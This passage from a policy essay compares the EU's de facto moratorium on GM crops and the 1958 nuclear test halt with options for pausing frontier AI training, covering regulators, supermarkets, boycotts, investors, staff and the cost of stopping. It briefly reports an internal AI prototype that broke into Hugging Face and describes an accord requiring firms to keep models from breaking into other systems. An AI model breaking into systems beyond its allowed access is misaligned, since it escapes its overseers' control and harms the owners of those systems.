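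### Why the Commission did not approve the crops itself

The voting figures explain why ministers could not approve a crop, but the directive did not leave the final decision to them. It required that after three months of deadlock the Commission "shall" adopt its proposal. Muñoz notes that the Council generally needs unanimity to depart from a Commission proposal, so ministers could not easily substitute a different decision. In law, 30 votes could delay a crop for about three months.

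The Council's own lawyers told ministers at the June meeting that the law did not allow them to suspend the directive, and the Commission agreed, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. The Commission wrote that it had a "clear legal obligation" to keep processing the more than a dozen applications then pending, BioWorld reported. Trittin, the German minister who chaired the meeting, told reporters that there would be a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999).

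The Commission nevertheless did not act on the applications. A spokesman for Ritt Bjerregaard, the environment commissioner, told The Independent that there "isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The Commission had put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly. It was also in no position to defy twelve governments. All its members had resigned in March 1999 after a report on fraud and mismanagement, and were staying on only until their successors arrived in September.

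The new Commission was more eager to restart approvals but would not force them through. It offered extra safeguards. Environment ministers meeting in Paris welcomed these but refused to lift the moratorium early. BioWorld reported that the same five governments still insisted on waiting for new rules.

Forcing an approval through might have achieved little anyway. Hostile governments could have used the safeguard clause to ban the crop at home. A national authority also had to give the final written consent and could fail to issue it, as France had done with two kinds of oilseed rape that the Commission approved in 1997. And the Commission needed these governments' votes for the stricter law it hoped would end the dispute.

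No one inside the Union forced the Commission to carry out its duty. The treaty allowed a member government to sue the Commission for failing to act. Britain argued that a halt would break European law, but it did not sue. Companies could complain only if the Commission had failed to address a decision to them, and it addressed its decisions on GM crops to governments.

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's moratorium on GM products, blaming both the national bans and the Commission's "wait-and-see" attitude, according to Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOS* (2006). The European side denied that any moratorium existed. According to the WTO's summary of the ruling (2006), the panel found that there had been one and that it had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. The panel also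 found that the national safeguard bans were not based on proper risk assessments. It rejected the complaint on several other points and did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

The panel did not settle who had done the blocking. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises its finding as acts or omissions by the five governments "and/or the European Commission". The events of 2004 are better evidence. That April the ministers again failed to reach a qualified majority, this time on the sweetcorn, and in May the Commission approved it. Deadlock remained normal afterwards. An official of the European Food Safety Authority told the British House of Commons' Science and Technology Committee that votes on GM products typically produce no qualified majority, so the procedure moves on to its later steps.

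Governments were deadlocked both before and after May 2004, so deadlock alone cannot have kept crops out. What changed was that the Commission began to use its power, which it could do more safely because the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded were now in force. The Commission was therefore the blocking actor in law, and the five governments made it politically easier for it to keep blocking than to stop.

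The WTO ruling came in September 2006, more than two years after approvals had restarted. The Commission called it obsolete, and had decided ten GM applications since the complaint (CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*). The complaint may have hurried the Commission in 2003 and 2004, but the halt still lasted more than five years, even though it probably broke both European and trade law.

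### The same crops in the United States

American regulators had cleared many of the crops that Europe was delaying. Since 1986 the federal government has regulated GM crops under its existing laws on plants, pesticides and food. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a crop could become a plant pest. The Environmental Protection Agency assesses crops that produce their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration invites companies to consult it about food safety. The Department of Agriculture cleared Monsanto's weedkiller-tolerant soya bean in 1994. By 2000, beans of this type covered more than half of the country's soya fields.

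All three agencies answer to the president, and no state governor has a vote in their decisions on GM crops. Opponents could delay a crop or keep it out of one area. In 2007 a federal court stopped further planting of a GM alfalfa because the Department of Agriculture had not studied its environmental effects properly. The department did the study, and farmers were sowing the alfalfa again in 2011. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, banned the growing of GM crops, but farmers in the rest of the state continued to grow them.

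Procedure explains only part of the difference between the two continents. Americans were also less hostile to GM food and had not been through the BSE crisis. But even if the governments of several large US states had been as hostile as those of France and Italy, they would have had no vote.

### One leader's order

The American government owned its nuclear bombs, the laboratories that designed them and the test sites, and the president approved each series of tests, so stopping the tests did not require refusing an applicant. In 1958, Eisenhower, Khrushchev and Macmillan led the only three countries testing nuclear weapons, and each could stop his country's tests with an announcement.

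This meant campaigners had few people to persuade, though persuading them was difficult. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in May 1954 that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot, and complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Burr and Montford write that he was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, so nothing happened. The commission and the Pentagon couldn't veto the president's decisions, but they controlled most of the secret information about weapons and fallout, and he had few other experts to consult until Killian's committee gained influence. Strauss's term as the commission's chairman ended in June 1958, less than two months before Eisenhower made his offer, but the Pentagon still wanted to test.

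If one person can order a halt, one person can also end it. Khrushchev was under pressure from his own military when he resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and he didn't need a legislature's permission.

A treaty is harder to abandon, but more people have to agree to it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have doomed it by testifying against it, so Kennedy had to bargain with officers who were formally his subordinates. The chiefs supported the treaty in return for promises about further testing and better monitoring of other countries, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The concessions included underground testing, which continued for the next three decades.

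### Who could stop frontier AI training

Private companies own the frontier models, and in the United States they don't need permission to start a training run. A moratorium campaign therefore can't appeal to a single owner, as the test ban campaign could, but it can choose among bodies that have power over some part of the process.

| Body | What it could stop | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
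| US president | American training runs, if Congress gave the authority | Training abroad |
| US Congress | American training runs, by passing a law | Training abroad |
| A US state | Training or sales within the state | Training in other states |
| Courts | Practices that break an existing law | Training that complies with the law |
| European Union | Sales in Europe and training there | Training in the United States and China |
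| Makers of chips and chip machines | The supply of new chips | Training on chips already installed |
| Towns and counties | A new data center on their land | Existing data centers and new ones elsewhere |

The president is the strongest single candidate but has much less legal power over AI companies than Eisenhower had over bomb tests. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had acted without authority from Congress. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to make companies report their largest training runs. Ordering a halt would go much further, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A president can still achieve a good deal by persuasion, because only five American companies do most of the frontier training and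 all of them want things from the federal government, such as contracts and permits for power supplies.

Congress could clearly order a national halt, but either chamber or the president can block the bill. States and courts can make training more expensive or push it elsewhere. Anthropic kept training models after it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

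The European Union could repeat what it did with GM crops. Under its AI Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that breaks the rules, but only in the European market. An American company that lost this market could keep training models for customers elsewhere, just as American farmers kept planting GM soya even though European shoppers disliked it.

The companies that supply chips come closer to having a physical veto. Manufacturers of the most advanced chips rely on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. If ASML stopped selling and servicing its machines, or TSMC stopped making AI chips, no other company could quickly take its place. The Dutch government can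 also restrict the supply, because it decides whether ASML may export its best machines. Governments already use such export controls against China.

But refusing to supply new chips would not stop training soon, because the companies already have so many. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, in about three days. A cut in supply would keep future runs from growing as planned and would have more effect as old chips wore out. A campaign also seems unlikely to persuade Nvidia, which earns most of its money from AI, to refuse its best customers.

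Campaigners have won only local refusals. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

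Each of these communities can block a building on its own land but cannot block training, since a developer can look for another site, abroad if necessary, and keep using its existing data centers. If enough places refused, the search would become slow and expensive, which would delay larger training runs. It would also delay data centers that only run existing models, which a moratorium on frontier AI training would not restrict.

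National bans on GM crops had effects beyond the countries that imposed them, because those governments also voted on approvals for the whole European Union. A town that turns down a data center has no similar vote at the national level. Its residents can elect members of Congress, but they would need a majority there to pass a moratorium.

### When nobody decides

What happens when nobody decides matters more than the rules about who may block. Under the European directive, a company had to wait for written consent, so a crop stayed off the market as long as officials and ministers did nothing. The Commission was legally supposed to break a deadlock, but it did nothing either. Neither the five governments nor the Commission ever had to win a vote for a moratorium.

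American AI companies may train any model that no law forbids, so training continues if Congress fails to act. In the US Senate, 41 of 100 senators can usually block a moratorium, and 34 can uphold a presidential veto of one. In the EU's Council of Ministers, 26 of 87 votes could block the approval of a GM crop. Both systems let a minority keep things as they are, which helped opponents of GM crops in Europe but helps AI developers in America.

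The same was true of nuclear tests once they had stopped. The Pentagon pressed constantly for new ones, but a test needed the president's approval. Eisenhower withheld it even after his pledge not to test had expired, and the halt lasted until Khrushchev decided to end it.

Requiring permission does not by itself halt an activity. The European Union approved GM crops under the directive until 1998, when several governments began to want delay. The requirement may also cover the wrong activity. China makes companies register chatbots with the authorities before releasing them to the public, but a company can train a model before registering.

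The charters in the Sanders–Casar bill would change the default for training in the United States, so a department that failed to act would prolong the halt, much as the Commission did when it failed to act. But the law would be hard to pass. The Council adopted its directive in April 1990, six years before the first GM soya reached a European port, when few farmers, shoppers or investors would have noticed an approval rule. AI companies, by contrast, already have more than a billion users and a great deal of money to defend the present default.

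### The White House accord

Trump had an opportunity to use his influence over the companies after the summer's break-ins. On 29 September 2026, the day the civil society groups called for a global moratorium, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. These companies included every leading American developer of frontier models and their main supplier of chips.

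*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and see that the problems get fixed.

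None of these people gets the power to stop a training run against the company's wishes. The outside auditor reports to the board, which could already halt training. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements either. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories disagreed about the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it does not propose making the auditor's approval a condition of further training. With a law like that, the auditor could block that training.

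The accord is good evidence of what Trump wants, but weaker evidence of what a president could do. He brought together the heads or senior executives of all five developers, and leaders of three of these companies had publicly backed a slower pace. A president who wanted a pause could have asked for one, at least among American companies, without waiting for Congress. Trump asked for audits instead, and on the same day promised not to "stifle" the technology.

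## Buyers who can refuse the product

A company that needs nobody's permission still needs customers, and they can refuse its product even if no government will. Persuading millions of shoppers one at a time is slow, so campaigners look for a firm between the maker and the shopper that would lose more from bad publicity than from dropping the product. Pressure on such firms, so that the makers lose their market, is the downstream market lever. For GM soya it worked like this:

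1. Campaigners tell shoppers that a supermarket puts GM soya in its own-brand food.
2. The supermarket, which has its name on the packet, drops the ingredient to protect its reputation.
3. The food manufacturers that supply it look for soya from ordinary plants.
4. Processors and grain traders ask farmers to keep ordinary beans apart from GM ones.
5. Farmers buy less GM seed, and the seed firm has less reason to develop new varieties.

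Each firm depends on its buyers, so the pressure passes from retailers back to the laboratories that develop the product. It can start without any protest from shoppers. Chinese farmers began growing GM tobacco commercially in 1992 but had stopped by 1997 because cigarette makers, especially American ones, worried that smokers would reject it (Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*).

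The lever has four requirements:

- A few large buyers stand between the maker and the public, so campaigners have to move only a handful of firms.
- Those buyers can get a substitute cheaply.
- The final customer gains little from the product and won't miss it.
- Someone can tell the product from the substitute.

### From Iceland to Unilever

Iceland, a British chain of frozen food shops, moved first, promising in March 1998 to keep GM ingredients out of all its own-label food from May. FWi's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reports that its chief executive, Malcolm Walker, had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, that would keep ordinary soya beans separate from GM ones. Many in the food industry said that nobody could guarantee GM-free imported soya. Walker later called the switch "very much my personal decision". Safeway, a larger chain, replied that it had helped to pioneer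 GM food and would label it instead.

Iceland then bought newspaper advertisements urging readers to lobby their MPs and other supermarkets, as FWi's *Iceland lobbies against GM foods in newspaper ads* (1998) reported. Because Iceland had already switched, it had a commercial reason to make its rivals' food look suspect.

Sainsbury's and Tesco, the two biggest chains, held out for about a year. Marks & Spencer gave way on 16 March 1999 and Sainsbury's a day later. According to FWi's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999), both founded a new consortium to look for non-GM ingredients, along with Carrefour of France, Delhaize of Belgium, Migros of Switzerland, Esselunga of Italy and Superquinn of Ireland.

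Tesco and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, followed on 27 April. Hours earlier, the minister in charge of GM policy had defended GM food to MPs. Greenpeace had agreed to help Tesco find suppliers, and it immediately named Nestlé as the next target, according to Waugh (1999) in *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*.

By early September the pressure had reached American farms. Archer Daniels Midland, one of the largest buyers of American soya and maize, asked its suppliers to keep non-GM crops separate. The company still backed the science, but said that "we must produce products that our customers will purchase" (BioCentury, *ADM tells farmers to segregate GM crops*, 1999).

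Supermarkets removed GM products even though only a minority of their customers objected to them. In a Tesco survey, one customer in four wanted GM products off the shelves, according to FWi's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when the peers asked how many, the share turned out to be rather small. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* reports this exchange and adds that even fewer customers wanted GM food. Keeping it would therefore have annoyed some customers and pleased almost none. Removing it was also a small job for Tesco, since only about 150 of its 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize.

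British shoppers had bought GM food when it saved them money. Sainsbury's and Safeway had sold clearly labelled cans of GM tomato purée for about 18 percent less by weight than ordinary purée. Mohorčich reports that it outsold all its competitors in the summer of 1996. GM soya offered shoppers no such saving and mainly benefited farmers, who could control weeds more easily.

### Labels and tests

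Genetically modified soya beans look like any others, and the American grain trade made them harder to identify by mixing beans from many farms in local stores, then again on barges and ships. Filling one ocean-going freighter took the harvest of nearly 300 farms, according to *GM Threshold for Non-GM Foods*, a UK Parliament briefing from October 1999. So much American soya was already GM that any ordinary shipment would contain some.

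From September 1998, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1139/98* (1998) required manufacturers to print "produced from genetically modified soya" (or maize) on the label if the food still contained modified DNA or protein. Most companies that expected those words to drive customers away changed their recipes instead. In January 2000 the European Commission approved a 1 percent threshold for each ingredient, so that accidental traces would not require a label.

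Inspectors could check a label with two kinds of test. One uses an antibody that sticks to the protein made by the inserted gene and produces a colour change. It cost about £10, and a version like a pregnancy test could find one GM bean in a thousand. The other copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to measure. To estimate how much of the soya is GM, a laboratory compares a stretch found only in GM soya with one found in all soya:

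GM share = amount of GM-only DNA ÷ amount of DNA common to all soya

*Tests now revealing minutest levels of GM matter in food* (Abel, 1998) reports that by October 1998 a British government laboratory could routinely run DNA tests for £135 a sample and identify which company's genes were present. If GM soya DNA makes up 2 percent of all the soya DNA in a sample, about 2 percent of the soya is GM.

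Neither test works well on heavily processed food, because processing breaks up protein and DNA. Refined soya oil may contain no trace of either. Sainsbury's still wanted its oil to come from non-GM plants, and only paperwork could show that it did. A farmer would sign a contract, sow tested seed, clean the harvester and seal the crop in containers that never entered the bulk system. American trade bodies estimated that these steps at least doubled costs. One processor that offered farmers a premium of about $6 a tonne got the GM content down to around 0.5 percent. Iceland had relied on contracts and audits from the start, months before the label law took effect.

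Labels let buyers refuse GM products, but buyers did not always do so. Soya oil from GM beans stayed on sale in Britain throughout. When stricter rules required distributors to label it in 2004, the distributors noticed no effect on sales.

### How much the supermarkets mattered

Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that scholars of protest had studied governments closely but paid too little attention to the industries under attack. An industry's economics, organisation and culture can help or hinder a movement, and she considers them a primary reason the anti-biotech movement succeeded in Western Europe.

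Mohorčich, drawing on a later book by Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, writes that twenty years of mergers had left Europe with a few powerful supermarket chains that competed fiercely, often on how good their food seemed. This made them easy to frighten and strong enough to change what the rest of the supply chain did. European food processors already had non-GM suppliers and didn't depend on Monsanto, but Monsanto badly needed the processors.

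In the United States, the firms that handled and processed crops were more concentrated than the shops. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, compare similar movements in Britain and the United States and conclude that the British movement effectively closed the market for GM food, while the American one had a negligible impact. But American campaigners won where a few big buyers dominated. Restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns over their french fries, and growers gave up the GM potato.

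The supermarkets cannot have started the moratorium, however. Harrison points out that national bans began in 1997, so the corporate campaigns reinforced a trend already under way. Approvals stopped in October 1998, when Iceland was the only one of these chains to have switched. The country with the strongest market pressure also did not have the firmest government. Britain's supermarkets led the withdrawal, but its ministers signed neither declaration in June 1999. Italy was one of the five blocking governments, although the market table in Weltagrarbericht's *North America and Europe (NAE) Report* shows that its food retailing was unconcentrated.

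The supermarkets probably made the halt easier to declare and to sustain. The five governments could cite "market confidence" in June because the market had visibly lost confidence that spring, and the halt kept out products that few shops wanted to sell.

Buyers' refusal did not stop the spread of GM crops either. The world's GM crop area doubled from 40 million hectares in 1999 to 81 million in 2004. American maize exports to the EU fell from about $300 million a year to less than a tenth of that, but analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service (2005) blamed the moratorium on approvals, not shoppers. Consumer pressure also faded. British supermarkets had also promised to sell no pork or poultry raised on GM feed, but nearly all dropped the promise between 2010 and 2013, with no noticeable reaction from customers.

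Campaigners against nuclear testing could not ask buyers to refuse the product, because the bombs had no customers. Parents in St. Louis could refuse contaminated milk, but that would have hurt dairy farmers rather than the Atomic Energy Commission. The test moratorium happened anyway, so a halt does not require buyers who can refuse.

### AI's customers

Frontier AI has a few big sellers and an enormous number of users, most of whom pay nothing. Only 2.9 percent of Americans pay for AI, according to payment card data from 174 million consumers (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Businesses pay much more, but they are also numerous and scattered across the economy.

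Buyers can easily switch AI products, but this usually doesn't take them away from frontier developers. A supermarket that dropped GM soya bought ordinary soya, whereas someone who drops ChatGPT will probably move to Claude or Gemini, whose makers are also training frontier models. The largest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year, which Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes as an opening for rivals. Easy switching also raises D, the extra loss to a company that stops while its rival continues, because customers who want the newest model would leave.

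The same switching suggests that paying customers see a benefit in each new model, whereas Tesco's customers saw none in GM food. Users would lose less from a halt to training than from giving up AI, because they would keep their current tools, but they would still miss the next improvement.

A business that signs a contract for a named model can easily identify the product, but its customers will find this much harder. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking and maps. Text also has no marker as reliable as a GM crop's gene sequence to show which model wrote it.

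Some large buyers have refused anyway. In September 2026 the school districts of New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban applies only through the end of middle school. But a seller can make refusal harder by tying AI to another product. In November more than 540 Google employees petitioned the company to stop cutting off Search for schools that turn off its AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools*).

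Other firms and people could also withhold something that developers need:

| Who could refuse | What they could withhold | Why training might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Payment for models | One firm's refusal barely matters, and it may fall behind competitors |
| Cloud firms | Computers, and a way to sell models | Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold stakes in developers and train models themselves |
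| App stores | Downloads to phones | People can use a chatbot in a browser, and Google runs one of the two main stores |
| Insurers | Cover for harm that AI does | Rich developers can set money aside, and governments can step in, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1957 |
| Investors | New money | Google and Meta can pay out of advertising profits |
| Staff | Skilled work | Other companies can take the work over |

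Cloud firms come closest to Europe's supermarkets, because there are few of them and developers depend on them. But they have no cheap substitute for the income from developers, and most people never see a cloud firm's name on an AI product.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign so far, QuitGPT, began in January 2026. Its organisers object to political donations by OpenAI's leadership and to the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. They say they chose a single product because the most effective boycotts have been "narrow and easy".

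The campaign took off at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks just after Anthropic refused similar terms. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). New downloads fell by 13 percent, and the campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) reports.

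These numbers are small beside ChatGPT's audience. About 250 million people worldwide were still using the mobile app each day, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*. If every signatory had been one of these users and had quit for good, the app would have lost 1 percent of them. Many would have been on the free version, which costs OpenAI money to run. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, wondered whether quitting ChatGPT would hurt the company by worrying investors or help it by cutting costs.

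The clearest effect of the QuitGPT boycott was to move customers to a competitor. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). Switching suits people who object to OpenAI's contracts, but it does nothing for a moratorium, which QuitGPT was not asking for.

The US government, a much bigger buyer, used its power in the opposite direction. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had rejected the limits Anthropic wanted on military use and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". For a developer that sells to governments, losing this customer may be a stronger warning than a week of poor app-store results.

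### Investors and the fall in AI shares

Harrison doubted in 2023 that corporate campaigns could stop AI development. He argued that AI had too many uses to boycott and that many models were free. He also argued that developers weren't building models for near-term profit, since OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022.

The claim about profit is still literally true. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). But a company that loses money depends on investors, who want to see sales grow. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in the autumn. QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, as OpenAI considered its own offering, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*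 (Caswell, 2026). Developers are therefore more exposed to their customers' opinions than they were in 2023, though mostly through investors.

Investors turned against GM crops. In May 1999 an analyst at Deutsche Bank predicted in a report called *GMOs are dead* that the market would come to treat GMOs as pariahs, according to edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*. Monsanto's shares fell from $51 that month to about $38 as investors noticed how worried consumers were, and the company came under pressure to sell part of its business, according to a press report republished by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy.

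AI-related shares fell about as steeply in the autumn of 2026, but no campaign caused the fall. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters attributed the worst day, 5 November, to doubts about financing and returns on AI spending, and to the post-election worry about data center construction. Only the construction worry has much to do with public opposition, and it concerns what politicians might do, not what customers had refused.

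A long fall, whatever caused it, would make it harder to raise money for larger training runs. It would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic first and leave Google and Meta further ahead, because they have other income.

### Staff

Employees have one clear success. In 2018 about 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and within months the company said it would not renew the contract. The programme continued with other contractors, and the US military used Palantir's version of Maven as its targeting system in the war on Iran.

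The most powerful staff action at an AI developer worked against slowing AI development. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many owned shares whose value depended on the company's growth. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government for help and did not threaten to stop work.

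Outside pressure can still change the balance inside a company. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of how the anti-biotech movement affected German drug companies, found that protest weakened biotechnology's advocates within the firms, divided company leaders, and made investment look less certain. Some firms responded by moving money out of biotechnology projects in Germany, though they did not necessarily give up the research.

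### Refusing one model and stopping the next

When a customer refuses a model, its developer has already trained it. The refusal affects the next training run only by reducing the developer's funds or expected sales. GM seed firms cut back development after losing buyers, but that took years, and farmers elsewhere kept buying their seed.

A developer can also train a model that it never sells. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was meant for internal use, so it had no customers who could refuse it. If such models speed up a company's own research, they are worth building even without direct sales.

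Buyers could target training more directly by setting conditions on how developers behave, as Sainsbury's did when it insisted on oil from ordinary soya, though no laboratory could tell it from oil made with GM soya. A large company or public body could offer to keep buying existing models only from developers that had stopped training more powerful ones. It would lose little at first, because the models it already used would still work. But no leading developer would qualify today, and a buyer acting alone would have to do without frontier models while its competitors kept them.

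## How much is given up by stopping

When a buyer, a company or a president halts an activity, the net loss is what that actor loses by stopping, minus the value of what it may still do. In the rule given earlier, this is V − A. A smoker who gives up cigarettes but may chew nicotine gum loses less than one who gives up nicotine altogether, and is more likely to succeed. The gum protects the lungs but leaves the addiction, and a halt that gives up little can likewise leave part of the problem in place.

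The developer of a technology, the state and the public each lose something different:

| Who loses | Nuclear tests | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data from tests, and perhaps laboratory staff | A market for seed | Future growth, though not today's sales |
| State | Better warheads | Very little, apart from a trade dispute | Military and economic advantage |
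| Public | Nothing that most people would notice | A tiny saving on some foods | Better tools, and earlier scientific and medical advances |

A loss affects the decision to stop only if the decision-maker cares about it. Monsanto's lost sales did not trouble the French environment minister, but an American president cannot dismiss losses at OpenAI or Nvidia as easily, because many of their workers and investors are American voters.

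### Dulles's calculation

Countries gave up the least by stopping nuclear tests just after a big series, when their laboratories had plenty of results to study. The three nuclear powers set off 116 explosions in 1958, about twice as many as the year before. In April, Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that Moscow had finished its tests, announced a halt "in bold headlines", and added "in small type" that it might resume if the Americans went ahead with theirs. The United States then timed its own halt in much the same way. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe had advised in March against stopping before the Hardtack series was over, and Eisenhower's offer took effect only after the series ended.

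According to the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, the United States would have tested designs for warheads in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of 1958. Its heavy warheads were already close to the greatest power achievable for their weight, but its light ones were far from it. If both countries tested indefinitely, both would approach the same limits, and the Soviet Union would improve faster because it was behind. Killian therefore argued that more tests would help the Soviet weapons programme more than the American one, but Bethe's group could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss.

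On 26 April, Dulles discussed the question with four outside advisers, and Strauss, Killian and Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, also made their cases. Dulles said that unless the United States soon showed it supported reducing arms, it might lose Japan, West Germany and Britain over the next few years. Killian questioned the need for five more years of tests to make marginal improvements. Dulles afterwards wrote in a State Department memo to Eisenhower that "the slight military gains appear to be outweighed by the political losses". He admitted that his summary perhaps sounded more definite than the discussion. Wittner recounts that Eisenhower telephoned the next morning to agree.

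The president kept to this view through the summer. When Teller and others reported enthusiastically in August on the latest tests, he replied that the new weapons were not as powerful "as is world opinion today". He told Strauss that the Atomic Energy Commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race, according to Burr and Montford.

### The case against stopping

Strauss thought a halt would bring less goodwill and a greater military loss than Dulles expected. He expected little goodwill because the praise for Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, had soon faded. He thought the military loss would be serious because the Soviet Union already had proven warheads for attack, while the United States still lacked warheads for shooting missiles down. These defensive warheads would have to be "clean", or low in fallout, because they would explode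 above Americans and their allies. Killian answered that firing every defensive warhead the country was expected to need would not raise radiation to a dangerous level.

Quarles accepted that American warheads were better but said that the two countries needed different things. Bethe's group had found the same. American missiles had to fly about 1,500 miles to reach their targets and Soviet ones about 1,000, so American warheads had to be lighter, and light warheads were the kind that further testing could improve most. A halt to testing by both sides would therefore hold the United States back more than the Soviet Union.

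The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that testing was the only way to develop more powerful warheads of a given weight, or to learn what the weapons did when they exploded. In *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, their chairman, Twining, restated their view that a halt made sense only as part of a larger agreement that also stopped weapons production. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the Chiefs, the Pentagon and the commission also warned that the two countries would build more bombs if they could not improve them.

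The opponents of the test moratorium were partly right. The American stockpile grew quickly during the moratorium, although the factories had been expanding for years. The military loss is clearer in the case of the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Tests in 1958 showed that an accident might set off a small nuclear explosion in it. The designers couldn't test a safer design during the halt, so they added a mechanical safety device. The device later turned out to jam, and many of the warheads might have failed in a war. Even so, Bethe told the State Department in November 1958 that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield", and Eisenhower never treated the remaining gaps as a reason to resume testing.

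General Alfred Gruenther, one of Dulles's four advisers, raised a different concern, that once the United States stopped testing, it would find it hard to start again. He was right, since Eisenhower did not resume testing even after his pledge expired. A temporary halt can therefore mean giving up more than its stated length suggests, and its opponents have reason to count the extra years.

How much a country gave up by stopping also depended on how far its weapons program had got. Britain had only just developed a hydrogen bomb and did not want to stop testing unless it could learn from American tests. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow more sharing of nuclear secrets, and Eisenhower agreed to give Macmillan the weapon design information he had asked for, so Britain had less to lose by stopping. France had no bomb, so a halt to testing would have meant giving up the weapon itself,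 and it refused.

### The underground outlet

An underground test takes place at the bottom of a shaft or in a tunnel, where the rock traps nearly all the radioactive material. Nearby instruments record the explosion before it destroys them. Designers learn most of what they want to know about a warhead, though underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones and reveal less about effects in the open air.

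American officials had this outlet in mind from the start. In March 1958, the draft announcement that Dulles attached to *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* promised that laboratory research would continue and said that much of any later testing could take place underground. In July, Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested restricting only fallout. The two countries could each limit their fallout to a fixed amount a year, or ban all fallout beyond the test sites and let everyone test underground.

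The State Department objected that the commission's plan would not freeze weapons development while the United States was ahead, and would not hinder new nuclear countries. The papers Herter sent to Killian, in *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*, set out both plans. Killian replied that the choice depended on the purpose. If the president wanted to ease tension and freeze Soviet capabilities, he should stop all tests. If he wanted to keep developing weapons while partly calming the public about fallout, the commission's plan would be enough.

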